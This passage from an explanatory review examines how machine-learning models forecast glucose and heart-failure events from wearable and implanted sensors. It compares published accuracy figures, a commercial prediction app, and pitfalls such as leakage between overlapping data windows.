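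The newest approach starts with general time-series models, such as Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM, that were pretrained on large collections of unrelated series. Researchers can apply these models to glucose as released or fine-tune them by training them briefly on glucose data.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting*, ran all of these methods on the same eight public datasets. They pooled 145 people with type 1 diabetes in one group and 404 people with type 2 or no diabetes in another. These are results for type 1 diabetes when each model had the past 24 hours of readings:

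| Method | RMSE to 30 min (mg/dL) | RMSE to 1 hour | RMSE to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading repeated | 12.7 | 21.0 | 33.7 |
| Elastic net | 10.2 | 18.0 | 30.1 |
| PatchTST | 10.5 | 18.1 | 29.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt Mini, as released | 11.3 | 18.9 | 31.3 |
| TimesFM 2.5, as released | 10.0 | 17.6 | 29.8 |
| Chronos-Bolt Mini, fine-tuned | 10.0 | 17.3 | 29.3 |

The pretrained models, used as released, did not consistently beat elastic net or PatchTST. TimesFM was slightly better than elastic net when it had a full day of history. With four hours of history, it was worse than elastic net one hour ahead (an error of 19.8 against 18.3), and two hours ahead it did no better than repeating the latest reading. An LSTM with four hours of history had an error of 18.1 one hour ahead, about the same as elastic net.

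Fine-tuning helped the two small Chronos-Bolt models most, cutting their error by 6.5% to 18.4% in type 1 diabetes. The gain was about as large for the 20% of participants none of whose data was used in training. TimesFM improved little, and it sometimes got slightly worse in the group without type 1 diabetes.

The best model in the table beats elastic net by 0.7 mg/dL at one hour, far less than the sensor's error. Elastic net, a linear model, accounts for most of the improvement over repeating the latest reading. A study that reports a new network without a tuned linear model for comparison therefore doesn't show whether the network improves on one. The comparison is limited because 145 people is a small training set for a large network, and because the team removed periods when an automated pump was controlling insulin, so the results apply to people who manage their own doses.

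### What meals, insulin and activity add

Past glucose readings don't show a meal eaten two minutes ago. To measure what meal records contribute, Zhang and colleagues used data on 44 people, none with type 1 diabetes, who had photographed their food and recorded its nutrients. They kept the glucose-only forecast fixed and trained a second part of the model to add a correction for each meal. The size of the correction depended on the food, and its timing followed a curve fitted to the data. The curve peaked 40 to 60 minutes after eating and reached zero by about three and a half hours.

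The correction lowered the RMSE only from 16.9 to 16.4 mg/dL over all two-hour forecasts, but from 28.8 to 24.5 in the two hours after a meal. For those hours, using nutrient amounts alone worked about as well (24.2), and using photographs alone gave 25.2. The photograph-only result may matter most in practice, because taking a picture is much less work than recording grams of fat.

The same experiment shows how RMSE can favor forecasts that are too smooth. CatBoost, a method built from decision trees, had a slightly lower RMSE after meals than the pretrained model when both had nutrient data (23.5 against 24.2), but its forecasts tracked the height of the meal peaks less well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models like CatBoost produce smoother curves, which lowers the error at each point but flattens the peaks that a user would want to know about.

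Insulin should matter most at one to two hours, since a dose keeps lowering glucose for several hours, but its contribution is hard to isolate. *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* (2026) lists 30-minute results on the OhioT1DM participants. A model with glucose alone had an RMSE of 18.3, one with glucose, insulin, carbohydrate and activity had 18.8, and an LSTM with glucose, insulin and carbohydrate had 16.1. Because the models differ as well as the inputs, these figures can't show which inputs helped. *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026) allows a better comparison because it runs each of five models with glucose alone and then adding carbohydrate, insulin or both. It also scores the forecasts that follow meals and correction doses.

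A lower forecast error wouldn't prove that a model correctly captures the effect of insulin, as *From Prediction to Practice* showed using simulated patients.

Activity data are even messier. Half of the OhioT1DM participants wore a band that counted steps and recorded heart rate, and the other half wore one that measured acceleration but not heart rate. Cinar and colleagues therefore had to leave out heart rate, and they converted steps to acceleration by assuming that every step covered 0.75 metres. If activity then adds little to the forecasts, the conversion may be the reason. Neumann (2025) had more uniform records for 79 people with type 1 diabetes, covering four weeks of exercise intensity and duration, steps, heart rate, and pump and meal data. But Neumann tested forecasts only up to 30 minutes ahead, which is a short time for the effect of exercise to develop.

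### Accuracy from 30 minutes to overnight

The standard forecast horizon is 30 minutes, partly because, as *MetaboNet-Bench* notes, it suits the control algorithms of automated insulin pumps. On the OhioT1DM data, the studies in the 2026 review mostly report a 30-minute RMSE of 16 to 21 mg/dL. Zhang and colleagues report about 10 mg/dL, but they average the error over every reading up to the horizon, including the one five minutes ahead, which is easier to predict. Scoring only the reading at the end of the horizon gives a larger error for an equally good model.

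Forecast error can depend more on who wears the sensor than on the choice of model. In *From Prediction to Practice*, three methods had 30-minute errors of 16 to 17 mg/dL in DCLP3, a trial in adults and teenagers, and 27 to 30 mg/dL in PEDAP, a trial in children under six. Within DCLP3, the better and worse models differed by about 2 mg/dL.

At one hour, the DCLP3 errors grow to 28–29 mg/dL. At two hours, *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* lists two neural networks, each with an RMSE of about 47 mg/dL on the OhioT1DM data. Suppose a model forecasts 110 mg/dL and its errors follow a bell curve. The chance that glucose will be below 70 is under 1% if the RMSE is 16, but about 20% if it is 47. A two-hour forecast can still help someone plan an afternoon, but a forecast in the safe range does little to rule out a low.

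Classifiers also become less accurate the further ahead they predict. For the participant whose results appear above, Cinar and colleagues' network recognised 32% of the moments one to two hours before a low, and 86% of the moments it assigned to that period were wrongly classified.

Overnight forecasts need to be ready at bedtime, when a person can still decide whether to eat something, because a sleeping person can't use a curve that updates every five minutes. An early rule needed no sensor. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, Schiffrin and colleagues advised people to eat carbohydrate if their bedtime glucose was under 120 mg/dL, and the rate of night-time lows was 13% in the control group and zero with the rule.

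*Predicting and Preventing Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes* (2020) describes a machine-learning model that forecasts the lowest glucose of the night from data covering the 15 hours before an 11 p.m. bedtime. Mosquera-Lopez and Jacobs trained it on 22,804 nights of glucose and insulin data from 124 people. They used support vector regression, which ignores errors smaller than a set margin, so the forecasts depend only on training nights at or beyond that margin. A forecast below a cut-off triggered a warning, and the team chose the cut-off by weighing the lows it caught against false alarms.

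They tested it on ten other people over four weeks. It predicted 94.1% of the night-time lows, with an AUROC of 0.86 and a specificity of 72%, so it gave false warnings on more than a quarter of the nights without a low. The 94.1% is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 71.3% to 99.9%, which is what 16 lows out of 17 would give. *Combining uncertainty aware predictive modeling* describes a later system that uses a neural network, estimates the network's uncertainty and recommends a bedtime snack, but its published benefit comes from simulated patients.

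Small tests like this are common in the field. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming hypoglycemia prediction in adult type 1 diabetes*, reviewed 18 models for adults, seven of them for overnight prediction. The median number of participants was 45, and they rated 16 of the 18 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias. One of the 18 is by Shao and colleagues, who later tested their model across populations. The pooled AUROC was 0.88, but they attribute almost all the variation between studies to real differences, chiefly in horizon, data and testing method. Because the pooled figure combines 30-minute alerts, exercise sessions and whole nights, it doesn't show how well models perform on any one of them.

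### Models pretrained on glucose

A team can pretrain a model on glucose data instead of using a general time-series model. The published example trained on the most people is GluFormer, which Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues described in *A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained it on more than 10 million readings from 10,812 adults, most of them without diabetes.

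*From Glucose Patterns to Health Outcomes* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a transformer that treats glucose readings much as a language model treats words. Each 15-minute reading goes into one of 460 bins between 40 and 500 mg/dL, and the model learns to predict the next bin from the earlier ones, with cross-entropy over the bins as the loss. The training needs no medical labels, because the target is the next reading. To generate a whole day, the model repeatedly adds its prediction to the history and predicts the next reading.

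The pretrained model also summarizes a person's recording as 1,024 numbers, which a simple regression can relate to medical outcomes. Most of the paper's results come from this use. The team tested the summaries in 19 outside cohorts totaling 6,044 people, from five countries and using eight sensor types. The cohorts included people with type 1, type 2 and gestational diabetes, prediabetes and obesity. In most comparisons, the summaries predicted laboratory results better than a standard estimate based on average glucose, though the predictions were often weak. Among women with gestational diabetes, for example, the summaries' correlation with hemoglobin was 0.42, against 0.15 for the standard estimate.

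In GluFormer's best-known result, from a cohort of 580 adults with a median follow-up of 11 years, the quarter with the highest predicted risk had 66% of the new diabetes cases and 69% of the cardiovascular deaths. The quarter with the lowest had 7% of the cases and none of the deaths. There were probably few deaths, since the 69.2% in the earlier version of the paper could be 9 out of 13. In that version, grouping the same people by HbA1c, a blood test of average glucose over the past two to three months, did not separate those who developed diabetes from those who didn't. This is surprising because doctors use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, and the comparison is worth repeating in a larger cohort.

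These results do not make GluFormer suitable for warning someone about low or high glucose on a particular night. Lutsker and colleagues used the model to generate days of glucose readings for people in the test set and compared them with the real recordings. Summary figures matched closely, with a correlation of 0.98 for average glucose and 0.89 for the share of time below 70. The curves matched less well, with a correlation of 0.15, which rose to 0.22 when the model also had the date and time, and to 0.50 when it had the meals as well.

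The two findings are compatible because how much time someone spends low is a fairly stable trait, whereas the hour of the next low depends on what they eat, inject and do. GluFormer can generate a plausible day of glucose readings for a person without predicting the next day's. Few of the adults in its training data would have been taking insulin. Johns Hopkins describes another model, CGM-LSM, that predicts glucose in the near future. Its researchers pretrained it on 15.96 million readings from 592 people with diabetes.

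GlucoFM, the model by Li and colleagues at Google, is much smaller. It was trained on 477 recordings and has 0.72 million trainable weights. It separates each day's glucose into a slow trend and short-term deviations, processes them in two parallel streams, and then combines them. During pretraining, the team hid at least half of the day's one-hour blocks and trained the model to predict its own internal description of the missing hours instead of the raw readings, which contain sensor noise.

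Most of its tests also concern traits of a person, such as diabetes risk or insulin resistance. It averaged 58.8 on PR-AUC, a measure like AUROC but more sensitive to false alarms when cases are rare. The best competing glucose-specific model that the team retrained on the same data averaged 54.7. That comparison favours compact models, because GluFormer's trained weights were not available and the team had to retrain it on far less data than it was designed for.

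In a test closer to short-term forecasting, Li and colleagues predicted the change in glucose over the two hours after each of 874 meals eaten by 34 people. When their model also used meal and patient details, its average absolute error was 21.9 mg/dL, compared with 22.9 for the best competing method and 27.7 for predicting the average response in the training data.

### A marketed example: Accu-Chek SmartGuide Predict

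Roche sells an app, Accu-Chek SmartGuide Predict, that covers three of these horizons. It works with the company's own glucose sensor and contains three separate models. *Clinical Usage and Potential Benefits of a Continuous Glucose Monitoring Predict App* (Glatzer, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the models' design. *Enhancing the Capabilities of Continuous Glucose Monitoring With a Predictive App* (Herrero, Andorrà and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Roche and IBM, reports the test results.

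| Model | What it predicts | Main inputs | Pooled test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Glucose Predict | A low within 30 minutes, below a level the user sets between 60 and 100 mg/dL | Sensor readings, last logged carbohydrate | Sensitivity 95.2%, specificity 98.9%, AUROC 0.958, average lead time 16.2 minutes |
| Glucose Predict | The curve for the next 2 hours | Sensor readings, logged carbohydrate and insulin, time of day | In error-grid zones A and B: 99.8% at 30 minutes, 98.7% at 1 hour, 96.3% at 2 hours |
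| Night Low Predict | Glucose below 70 mg/dL in the 7 hours after bedtime | Current and past individual data | Sensitivity 55.3%, specificity 91.6%, AUROC 0.859 |

Roche trained the models on population data and personalises the predictions by feeding in up to 28 days of the user's own data. The two daytime models update every five minutes. Glatzer and colleagues advise users to act on the first 45 minutes of the two-hour curve and use the rest to prepare, which is consistent with how quickly errors grow as the models predict further ahead.

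The tests covered 21 people with type 1 diabetes on daily injections, 226 with type 1 diabetes on pumps and 59 with type 2 diabetes on injections. (A German brochure, Roche's *Erweiterte Möglichkeiten des kontinuierlichen Glukosemonitorings mit einer prädiktiven App* (2025), says that the company developed the functions on these people. The paper presents them as test data, and the difference matters, because a model tends to look better on people it has learned from.)

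The 30-minute model is the most convincing of the three. Its sensitivity was about 95% in every group, and its average lead time ranged only from 15.4 to 16.4 minutes, long enough to eat something. The percentages for the two-hour curve are less impressive. In *From Prediction to Practice*, a traditional linear time-series model had 98.9% of its one-hour forecasts in zones A and B of the same error grid, slightly more than Roche's 98.7%. The patients were different, so these results don't show which model is better, but they do suggest that nearly any reasonable forecast scores well by this measure. The brochure's comparison with a simple model that imitates a user judging from the last 30 minutes of readings is more useful. The app did better than that model, and its advantage was largest at two hours.

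At night the app misses almost half of the lows. Its accuracy is 86.5%, but the published figures imply that a low occurred on about 14% of nights, so an app that never gave a warning would have been right on 86% of nights. The same figures imply that a low followed about half of the app's warnings.

According to Roche, the AUROC was 0.902 for the first half of the night and 0.730 for the second, and among pump users it was only 0.644 in the second half. Glucose at bedtime is informative about the next few hours and much less so about 5 a.m. The split still has a practical use, because Glatzer and colleagues recommend plain carbohydrate for an early low and a snack with fat and protein for a late one. (An analysis of 249 adults, which The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care* reports, compared nights with and without the feature.)

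Glatzer and colleagues write that the app's forecasts are worse just after a meal if the user hasn't logged the carbohydrate and insulin, and that no forecast can anticipate a meal an hour away. According to Accu-Chek's guidance, the predictions also don't account for physical activity or alcohol. Both can cause lows many hours later, often at night, when the app's predictions are already weakest.

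## Training models to anticipate worsening heart failure and other cardiovascular events

Models that anticipate worsening heart failure have far fewer labels to train on than glucose models. No sensor records the event directly, so the labels come from clinicians' decisions.

*A Multisensor Algorithm Predicts Heart Failure Events in Patients With Implanted Devices*, by Boehmer, Hariharan and colleagues, reports 50 heart-failure events in 320 patient-years of follow-up among the 400 patients in the test group of MultiSENSE, the study of implanted devices. In the study by Koutroukas and colleagues, people with insulin-treated diabetes had about five lows a week each, so one person would have 50 lows in about ten weeks.

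Having so few events limits how complicated a model can be. An old rule of thumb in statistics is to have ten events per input in a simple regression. LINK-HF, the chest-patch study, had 24 heart-failure admissions, which would allow two inputs, and a neural network with thousands of weights could memorise all 24. Having few events also makes the results imprecise. The MultiSENSE algorithm caught 70% of the 50 events, with a confidence interval of 55% to 82%.

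Researchers mostly get around the shortage of events by training models on more plentiful data, such as readings from a patient's stable days or results from a laboratory test that everyone in the study can take.

### Scoring departures from a patient's normal pattern

Stehlik, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2020) describe the LINK-HF study in *Continuous Wearable Monitoring Analytics Predict Heart Failure Hospitalization*. They recruited 100 patients who were being discharged from four US veterans' hospitals after an admission for heart failure. Each patient wore a chest patch for up to 90 days, and a phone sent the patch's data to a server.

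The core of their method is similarity-based modelling, which needs no examples of decompensation and is also used on aircraft engines. For every minute, the software computes heart rate, breathing rate, activity and posture. In the first three days at home, it stores how these vary together. After that, it estimates what the vital signs should be in each new minute by interpolating between the stored minutes that most resemble it.

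Suppose a patient's baseline is 62 heartbeats and 14 breaths a minute when lying down, and 95 and 22 when walking. Two weeks later, readings of 96 and 22 while walking match the baseline. Readings of 80 and 19 while lying still do not, because the model predicts values close to 62 and 14. An alarm set at 90 beats per minute would go off during the walk and miss the change at rest.

The software combines the gaps between expected and actual values into an index from −1 to 1, where zero means no change from baseline and higher values mean the patient's condition is worse. It averages the index over each day and raises an alert if the average passes a threshold. Nobody on the care team saw the alerts during the study, so the alerts could not change the outcomes they were meant to predict.

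With the threshold at 0.03, specificity was about 85%. Stehlik and colleagues counted an admission as detected if an alert came on any of the ten days before it, which gave a sensitivity of 76%. When they instead set a separate period for each admission, using evidence such as when the symptoms began, sensitivity rose to 87.5%. The median lead time was 6.5 days with both methods.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the scoring gives the model up to ten chances to catch each admission but judges false alarms one day at a time. Imagine software that raises alerts at random on 15% of days. Its specificity is 85%, and the chance that at least one alert falls in the ten days before an admission is

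1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

So luck alone could give a sensitivity of 80%. Scored this way, random alerts would also have an AUROC of about 0.91 rather than 0.5, compared with 0.86 for LINK-HF. This comparison is too harsh on LINK-HF because real alerts come in runs. An index that is high one day is usually still high the next, and random runs of alerts would catch fewer admissions than random single days. Stehlik and colleagues knew about the problem and raised the line for random guessing on their charts. But they gave the random process only as many days as their own model had needed to raise its first alert, which lowers the line.

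Their other analysis avoids the problem by comparing the time to admission after a first alert with the time to admission among patients who had no alert. The two groups differed clearly (P = 0.001). This is the better evidence that the index is informative, though it doesn't give a sensitivity.

The study omitted five events for lack of data. Stehlik and colleagues calculate that counting all five as misses would lower the sensitivity for heart-failure admissions from 87.5%, the more generous estimate, to 72.4%. With the fixed ten-day period and all 27 heart-failure admissions in the study, the sensitivity comes to about 70%.

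LINK-HF had no separate test group. The basic method came from an earlier pilot study, but the team chose a three-day baseline instead of a two-day one only after seeing how much data the patients were producing. All but two of the patients were men, and six of the sixteen authors worked for PhysIQ, the company that supplied the software. The method looks for gradual change, so it may miss sudden events. None of the six patients who had a sudden cardiac death had an alert in the ten days before.

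LINK-HF's early baseline may be another weak point, as results from an earlier trial, SENSE-HF, suggest. *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring* (Assa, Vernooy and van Stipdonk, 2023) reviews that trial, in which an implant raised an alert when chest impedance fell below the patient's reference level. It caught 5.3% of admissions in the second month after implantation and 42.1% of those after day 148. Many patients probably still carried excess fluid at the start, so their reference levels reflected a congested chest.

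### Combining implant signals into one index

In an early study of 34 patients, impedance alone caught 77% of admissions, according to Assa and colleagues, but in the 501 patients of SENSE-HF it caught 21% over the first six months. Pneumonia, anaemia and irregular heart rhythms also change impedance, and some people decompensate without much fluid in the lungs. Manufacturers therefore began to combine impedance with other signals that their implants already record.

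The simplest way to combine warning signs is to count them, giving each the same weight. In PARTNERS HF, a study of 694 patients with Medtronic devices, patients were classed as positive if their fluid measure was very high or if they had any two of eight warning signs. The signs included a night heart rate above 85 for a week, an hour or less of activity a day, and more than six hours of atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers) in one day. Patients who met this rule were admitted with lung congestion in the following month at 5.5 times the rate of those who did not, compared with 2.7 times for the fluid measure alone.

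HeartLogic, from Boston Scientific, is a more elaborate version that runs on the company's defibrillators and on its devices for resynchronising the heartbeat. Feijen, Egorova and colleagues (2021), in *Early Detection of Fluid Retention in Patients with Advanced Heart Failure*, describe the inputs:

- heart sounds, which a motion sensor in the device picks up as vibrations
- impedance across the chest
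- the rate and depth of breathing, which the device derives from changes in impedance
- heart rate at night
- physical activity.

The first heart sound comes as the heart contracts, and it tends to get fainter when the contraction weakens. A third sound sometimes follows as blood rushes into the heart's main chamber, and in adults with heart failure it often means that the pressure there is too high. A loud third sound together with a faint first sound is therefore a bad sign.

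The device spends about 30 days learning the patient's usual values. It then calculates daily how much each signal has worsened and combines the results into one index. When the index reaches 16, a home transmitter alerts the clinic. The alert stays on, with a weekly reminder, until the index falls below 6, so an index that moves between 14 and 17 produces one long alert rather than several short ones.

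Boston Scientific has not released the formula, and published descriptions of its baseline differ. Feijen and colleagues write that the device compares new readings with the calibration period, whereas *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring* describes a moving baseline, which can hide a slow decline.

Feijen and colleagues describe a 69-year-old man whose index was 8 in January and reached 17 on 5 February. When the clinic phoned, he reported no symptoms. Two weeks later the index was 25 and he still felt fine, although he admitted to consuming more salt and fluid than his doctors had advised. A clinic visit revealed that his exercise capacity had declined over the previous weeks. A single case proves little, but this one illustrates how an early alert can occur while the patient reports feeling well.

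Boehmer and colleagues built the index on data from 500 patients and kept the data of another 400 sealed until the final test, which is a stronger design than LINK-HF's. The index had a sensitivity of 70%, which exceeded their modest target of 40%, and it produced 1.47 unexplained alerts per patient each year, below their limit of two. The median lead time was 34 days, and a quarter of the detected events had a lead time of more than 66 days.

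Stehlik and colleagues, whose own product competes with HeartLogic, doubt that such a long lead time is a strength. They suggest that HeartLogic may be identifying patients at high long-term risk instead of detecting an approaching event. A warning of 34 days is plausible, because pressure in the heart can rise weeks before symptoms appear. But alerts can last for weeks, and Feijen and colleagues report that patients spent 12% to 17% of their time in one. An alert that stays on that long in the sickest patients will often be on when an event happens, regardless of what triggered the alert.

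Patients had 0.80 events a year during alerts and 0.08 outside them, which fits both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the weeks before an event with other weeks in the same patient's record, to control for how ill each patient generally is.

Another implant study, SELENE-HF, allows a partial check. Its algorithm combined daily signals from Biotronik devices with a standard risk score calculated once, at the start. Without the risk score, sensitivity stayed at 65.5% and false alerts rose only from 0.69 to 0.76 per patient per year, so most of the algorithm's performance came from the daily signals. This doesn't settle the matter, because those signals also reflect how ill a patient generally is.

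### Estimating a clinical measurement from a wearable

TRUE-HF, the Toronto study, used a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) to estimate peak oxygen uptake from Apple Watch data. Every participant can take the fitness test that measures peak oxygen uptake, so this approach avoids the shortage of hospital admissions to train on.

According to UHN (2026), participants took a laboratory exercise test at the start and end of a three-month period, and wore the watch during their usual activities in between. The model used data such as heart rate, physical activity and blood oxygen. The team trained it on 154 patients and held out 63 others. The watch estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the laboratory results, according to the abstract in the University of Toronto's *New Publication from the McIntosh Lab* (2026).

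Participants reported admissions and other unplanned care in daily surveys. Clinical Trials Arena writes that the researchers checked these reports against medical records. Together, the surveys and checks should give more accurate dates than a questionnaire at the end of a study. The study's main result, the 3.62 times higher risk with each 10% drop, is a hazard ratio. The events came a median of 7.4 days after the first drop of that size.

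The correlation of 0.85 mostly reflects differences between people, so it is limited evidence that the model can detect the changes within one person that warnings depend on. A model that gave each patient an unchanging, roughly correct value would correlate well with the laboratory tests but never issue a warning.

The size of the error matters as well. If peak oxygen uptake varies between patients with a standard deviation of 5 units, a correlation of 0.85 leaves a typical error of about 2.6 units. For a patient with an uptake of 15 units, a 10% drop is only 1.5 units. If the model's error for that patient is about the same every day, comparing one day with another cancels it out, and the drop is still visible. If the error varies from day to day, many apparent drops will be noise.

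The hazard ratio is therefore the more important result, since it shows whether drops in the estimate are linked to the risk of an event. Its confidence interval runs from 1.37 to 9.55, so the true effect could be small or very large. A reduced version of the model found a weaker link in Fitbit users, which a later section covers. Apple supplied 200 phones and watches and commented on the manuscript, and the researchers are looking into a patent on the model.

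SEISMIC-HF 1 uses the same strategy with a measurement closer to the cause of decompensation. Doctors estimate the pressure on the left side of the heart by passing a catheter through the right side into a branch of the pulmonary artery and blocking the branch with a small balloon. The pressure beyond the balloon, called the wedge pressure, is close to the pressure on the left side. Because this is an invasive hospital procedure, doctors can't repeat it every day.

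The study's wearable sensor, CardioTag, records an electrocardiogram, the pulse in the skin (with light) and the tiny vibrations that each heartbeat sends through the chest. Together these time the stages of a heartbeat. Cheema and Tibrewala (2025), in *SEISMIC-HF 1*, report that 943 patients at 15 US sites wore it while they had a catheter test that their doctors had already ordered. (Tibrewala is also listed as an author of the study's conference presentation, so this commentary is not an independent one.)

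The investigators built the model only for the 310 patients whose hearts pumped out 40% or less of the blood they held with each beat. A quarter of these patients' recordings failed quality control, even though staff made them in a hospital. The investigators used 80% of the remaining 233 for training and 20%, about 47 patients, for testing.

In the test group, the sensor's estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the catheter readings and were on average 1 mmHg too high. *Noninvasive Pulmonary Capillary Wedge Pressure Estimation in Heart Failure Patients* (2025) gives limits of agreement from −9.9 to 11.9 mmHg, the range that should contain about 95% of the errors. For a true pressure of 18 mmHg, the sensor could therefore show a value from about 8 to 30 mmHg. In the 2008 study of implanted monitors, pressure rose by only 3 to 5 mmHg before decompensation.

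An implant doesn't necessarily match catheter readings much better, though. *Application of Telemedicine in the Management of Cardiovascular Diseases* describes a sensor called V-LAP, which doctors place in the wall between the heart's upper chambers to measure the left-side pressure directly. In a trial of 30 patients, the differences between its readings and the catheter's wedge pressure had a standard deviation of 4.9 mmHg, compared with 5.6 for CardioTag. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from error in the catheter reading.

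An implant has the advantage of measuring the same person every day, so a steady error matters little. SEISMIC-HF 1 compared the patch with a single catheter procedure per patient in the clinic, which can't show whether the patch would track a rise of 4 mmHg in someone at home. Cheema and Tibrewala say next steps include testing the patch at home and in patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly, who make up at least half of people with heart failure.

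### What a hazard ratio means for one patient

A hazard is the rate at which an event happens at a given moment among people who haven't had it yet. A hazard ratio compares the rates in two groups. The usual statistical model for a result such as TRUE-HF's is

h(t) = h₀(t) × 3.62ᵏ

where h₀(t) is the hazard for a patient whose fitness estimate hasn't dropped and k is the number of 10% drops. One drop multiplies the hazard by 3.62, and two multiply it by about 13. The second number follows from the formula, whether or not any patient in the study dropped that far.

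The ratio doesn't give anyone's actual risk, because that depends on h₀(t). Here is what the same ratio means for three patients with different starting risks:

| Risk of unplanned care this week without a drop | Risk after a 10% drop |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 17% |

The first patient can probably wait for a routine appointment, while the third should get a call today. In the middle row, about 96 of every 100 patients with a drop will get through the week without unplanned care. The confidence interval for the 3.6% is 1.4% to 9%.

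A hazard ratio also doesn't measure how many events the warning would catch. If 1,000 of 10,000 patient-weeks at the middle level of risk follow a drop, those weeks produce about 36 events and the other 9,000 produce about 90. The drop comes before only 36 of the 126 events, a sensitivity of 29%, even though the risk more than triples after a drop. If drops were more common, the warning would catch more events but raise more false alarms. The median of 7.4 days is similarly limited because it covers only patients who needed care after a drop, not those who recovered.

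Medtronic's score for implanted devices shows the same pattern in real patients. It uses a network of conditional probabilities to combine signals such as impedance, activity and night heart rate, and sorts each patient's month into low, medium or high risk. Assa and colleagues tested it on 1,224 patients from the RAFT trial and found that 2.61% of high-risk months were followed by a heart-failure admission within 30 days, compared with 0.21% of low-risk months. The relative risk is more than ten, but about 97 of every 100 high-risk months were not followed by an admission in that time.

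### Simple trends from a wristband

In the Fitbit study by Ivezić and colleagues, 51 of the 249 participants had at least one emergency visit or admission in the 180 days, and there were 80 visits in all. With so few events, a simple model may do as well as a complicated one. The study used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability.

The regression used the average of each input over a participant's first two weeks to predict whether that person would have any hospital visit in the rest of the study, a narrower task than issuing a daily alert. The team tested it by predicting the outcome for each participant in turn after training on everyone else. They excluded the 72 people who had no app, and therefore no symptom reports, from this part.

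| Inputs from the first two weeks | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.671 | 0.273 |
| Resting heart rate | 0.442 | 0.136 |
| Symptom reports | 0.525 | 0.313 |
| Steps and heart rate | 0.651 | 0.310 |
| Steps, heart rate and symptoms | 0.642 | 0.322 |

Steps alone ranked people best, and adding the other inputs made the ranking slightly worse. PR-AUC improved a little when the team added symptoms, but the differences are small. (The 0.442 for heart rate doesn't mean that a low heart rate is dangerous. Useless inputs often score a little below 0.5 when researchers leave out one person at a time.)

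An AUROC of 0.67 is weak, and it measures how well the predictions identify who will get worse rather than when. People who later had a visit walked less than the others even in randomly chosen weeks long before it. Their step counts seemed to fall further in the last two weeks before the visit, but the decline was not statistically significant. A low step count is mostly a sign of being ill, and Ivezić and colleagues suggest that clinics use it to decide whom to monitor closely.

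The rise in resting heart rate in the three days before a visit is the more interesting finding for anyone building an alert, because it provides the within-patient comparison missing from the HeartLogic results.

The finding is also fragile. The team found no significant difference between the full three weeks before a visit and the same patients' earlier weeks, and it seems to have chosen the three-day comparison after inspecting the curves. It did not test the rise as an alert, so the sensitivity and false-alarm rate are unknown. Because the study counted hospital visits for any reason, part of the rise could come from infections, which also speed up the heart. Infections would still be worth knowing about, but they aren't treated with diuretics.

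### Blood pressure crises, atrial fibrillation and voice

A hypertensive crisis is a spike in blood pressure, usually defined as above 180/120 mmHg, that can damage the brain, heart or kidneys. According to American Heart Association research reported in *The wearable on your wrist can predict blood pressure crisis events* (Sarwar, 2026), consumer wearables can help predict these crises up to three days in advance. Three days would be enough time to check blood pressure with a cuff and adjust medication, but that is the longest warning, and the typical one may be much shorter.

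Hypertensive crises are also hard to label, because many people with very high blood pressure feel nothing, and the crisis goes unrecorded unless they happen to use a cuff. A model trained on emergency visits will learn to predict the crises that cause symptoms, plus whatever else makes people go to hospital. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every participant a cuff and a measurement schedule, but the study will be smaller.

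Atrial fibrillation is easier to label, because an electrocardiogram records the irregular rhythm directly and an implant can log the start of each episode. In this respect it resembles glucose. Most of the examples come from people who have frequent episodes, so a model may learn a good deal about predicting their next episode but little about predicting a first episode in someone else. Atrial fibrillation is also an input to the heart-failure scores. The PARTNERS HF rule counted long episodes and a fast heart rate during them as two separate warning signs, and the SELENE-HF algorithm used the time spent in abnormal upper-chamber rhythms.

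HearO, an app from the Israeli company Cordio Medical, applies the personal-baseline method to speech. Patients record set sentences on a phone, and the software compares each recording with earlier ones from the same person. The idea is that congestion changes the voice, because fluid swells the soft tissue that shapes speech and makes breathing harder. The app needs no device beyond the phone, but it shares a difficulty with LINK-HF, because the baseline has to be recorded while the patient is free of excess fluid. A cold or a badly placed microphone can also change how a voice sounds in a recording, and a model has to learn to distinguish these changes from congestion using the few recordings that come before a real decompensation.

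## Testing a model on patients from its own study

Because a model can memorise its training data, researchers hold some data back. They fit the model on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions and pick a cut-off, and score the finished model on a test set. When patients are scarce, they use cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five parts, and each time train on four and test on the remaining one. In the leave-one-patient-out version, each part is one patient's data.

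Testing a model on patients from its own study is called internal validation. A good result doesn't show that the model will work in another hospital or with another sensor; showing that requires external validation. Internal validation is also easy to get wrong with sensor data.

### How near-copies get into the test data

Suppose a model reads a 24-hour window of 288 CGM readings and makes a new prediction every five minutes. Each new window drops the oldest reading and adds the latest, so consecutive windows share 287 of their 288 readings. In general, two windows of L readings that start s readings apart share a fraction (L − s)/L of their readings, which is 99.7% here.

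If the windows are split at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test window also land in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test windows have a near-copy in the training data, usually with the same label, since a low that is coming at 2:00 is generally still coming at 2:05. A model could score very well by finding the most similar training window and repeating its label, without learning anything about glucose. This is an example of leakage, in which information that the model would not have in real use gets into its training or its inputs.

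*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports how much the overlap can matter. With a random split and all other settings equal, starting a window every 100 readings instead of every 2 cut the models' average precision across classes by a median of 0.256. (Some of that drop may come from having fewer windows to train on.)

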